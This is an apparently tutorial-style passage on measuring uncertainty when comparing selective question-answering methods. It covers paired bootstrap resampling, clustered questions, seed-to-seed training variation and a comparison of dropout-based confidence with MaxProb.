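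An uncertainty of 0.7 points in accuracy corresponds to roughly 2 points of coverage, because MaxProb loses about 2.7 points of coverage for each point of accuracy gained between the 80% and 90% targets. The calibrator's lead of 8.4 points is well above this uncertainty, but a lead of one or two points on a single test set could easily be due to chance.

The uncertainty is much greater with a small test set. If a system answers 25 of 500 questions (5% coverage) and gets 23 right, its measured accuracy is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 98%. Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within two percentage points takes about 860 answered questions, which at 5% coverage requires a test set of about 17,000.

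### Comparing two methods on the same questions

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from one sample of questions to another. The researcher draws N questions at random from a test set of N, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric. After doing this 1,000 times or more, the researcher takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

In a paired bootstrap, each resample uses the same questions for both methods, and the researcher records the difference between their scores. This removes much of the variation, because a resample with many hard questions usually makes both methods score worse. Suppose each method's coverage has a standard error of 2 points and the two are correlated at 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.3 points, compared with 2.8 if each method had its own sample of questions. For coverage at a target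 accuracy, the researcher has to find the threshold again in every resample.

Kamath and colleagues used a paired bootstrap with 1,000 resamples to compare the calibrator with MaxProb on the retrained models. The calibrator's AURC was 1.14 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.69. This is good evidence that the difference is not due to the choice of questions.

A bootstrap can also show that a result depends on one answer. In a large test set, a given answer is missing from about 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in 26%, so the interval will be wide if a single confident error has a large effect on AURC. But resampling cannot correct a mistaken grade, because every copy of the answer has the same grade.

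Traub and colleagues tested the results from their 500 resamples for significance, correcting for the number of comparisons. This probably overstates the certainty of their rankings, because more resamples would make smaller differences significant even though the test set still contained the same images. A confidence interval for the difference doesn't have this problem.

### Related questions

The ordinary bootstrap assumes that the questions are independent. But SQuAD has several questions about most passages, and a passage that confuses the model can cause several errors at once. The researcher should therefore resample whole passages and keep all the questions about each one.

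Suppose a test set has five questions per passage, and the grades for questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of measured accuracy is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be with independent questions. A test set of 8,000 questions therefore gives only as much information about accuracy as about 4,400 independent ones.

Gu, Santana and Cruz (2026), in *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering*, apply the same principle to questions about images. Their proposed procedure uses only one question per image to certify a threshold, because its guarantee requires independent examples. They have not yet tested the procedure on a model, so the paper does not show how much this precaution matters.

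### Variation between training runs

Resampling questions also leaves out the variation from training, since a model retrained with a different random seed will give somewhat different answers and confidence scores. Kamath and colleagues trained the SQuAD model once and averaged results over ten random splits of the calibrator's training data. Their confidence interval therefore doesn't include how much the results would change if the SQuAD model were retrained.

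Gu and Hopkins trained BERT-base ten times on each of six language classification tasks, including judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. They compared MaxProb with several other methods of estimating confidence, and scored each by refinement, a metric that equals AUROC when there are no ties. Every method's results varied considerably from run to run, so a single run could have made a weak method look good.

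Only test-time dropout (Monte Carlo dropout) was clearly better than MaxProb. Over the 60 combinations of task and training run, it won an estimated 62% to 85% of the time, with 95% confidence. This held whether confidence was scored by the mean probability or by how little the probability varied. The other methods, including a score based on distance from training examples and two special training losses, showed no clear advantage.

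That interval is about what 44 wins in 60 independent comparisons would give. But the ten runs on each task share the same test questions, so the comparisons are not fully independent and the uncertainty is probably greater. In the extreme case, if all ten runs on each task had the same winner, there would be only six independent results, too few to rule out an even chance. The number of wins also doesn't measure the size of the improvement, which matters for a method that needs as much computation as dropout.

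Repeated training does not show how a method will perform in a new domain either. Dropout variance usually beat MaxProb in Gu and Hopkins's tests, which used only familiar kinds of text, but it did far worse than MaxProb on the mixed test sets of the 2020 experiment.
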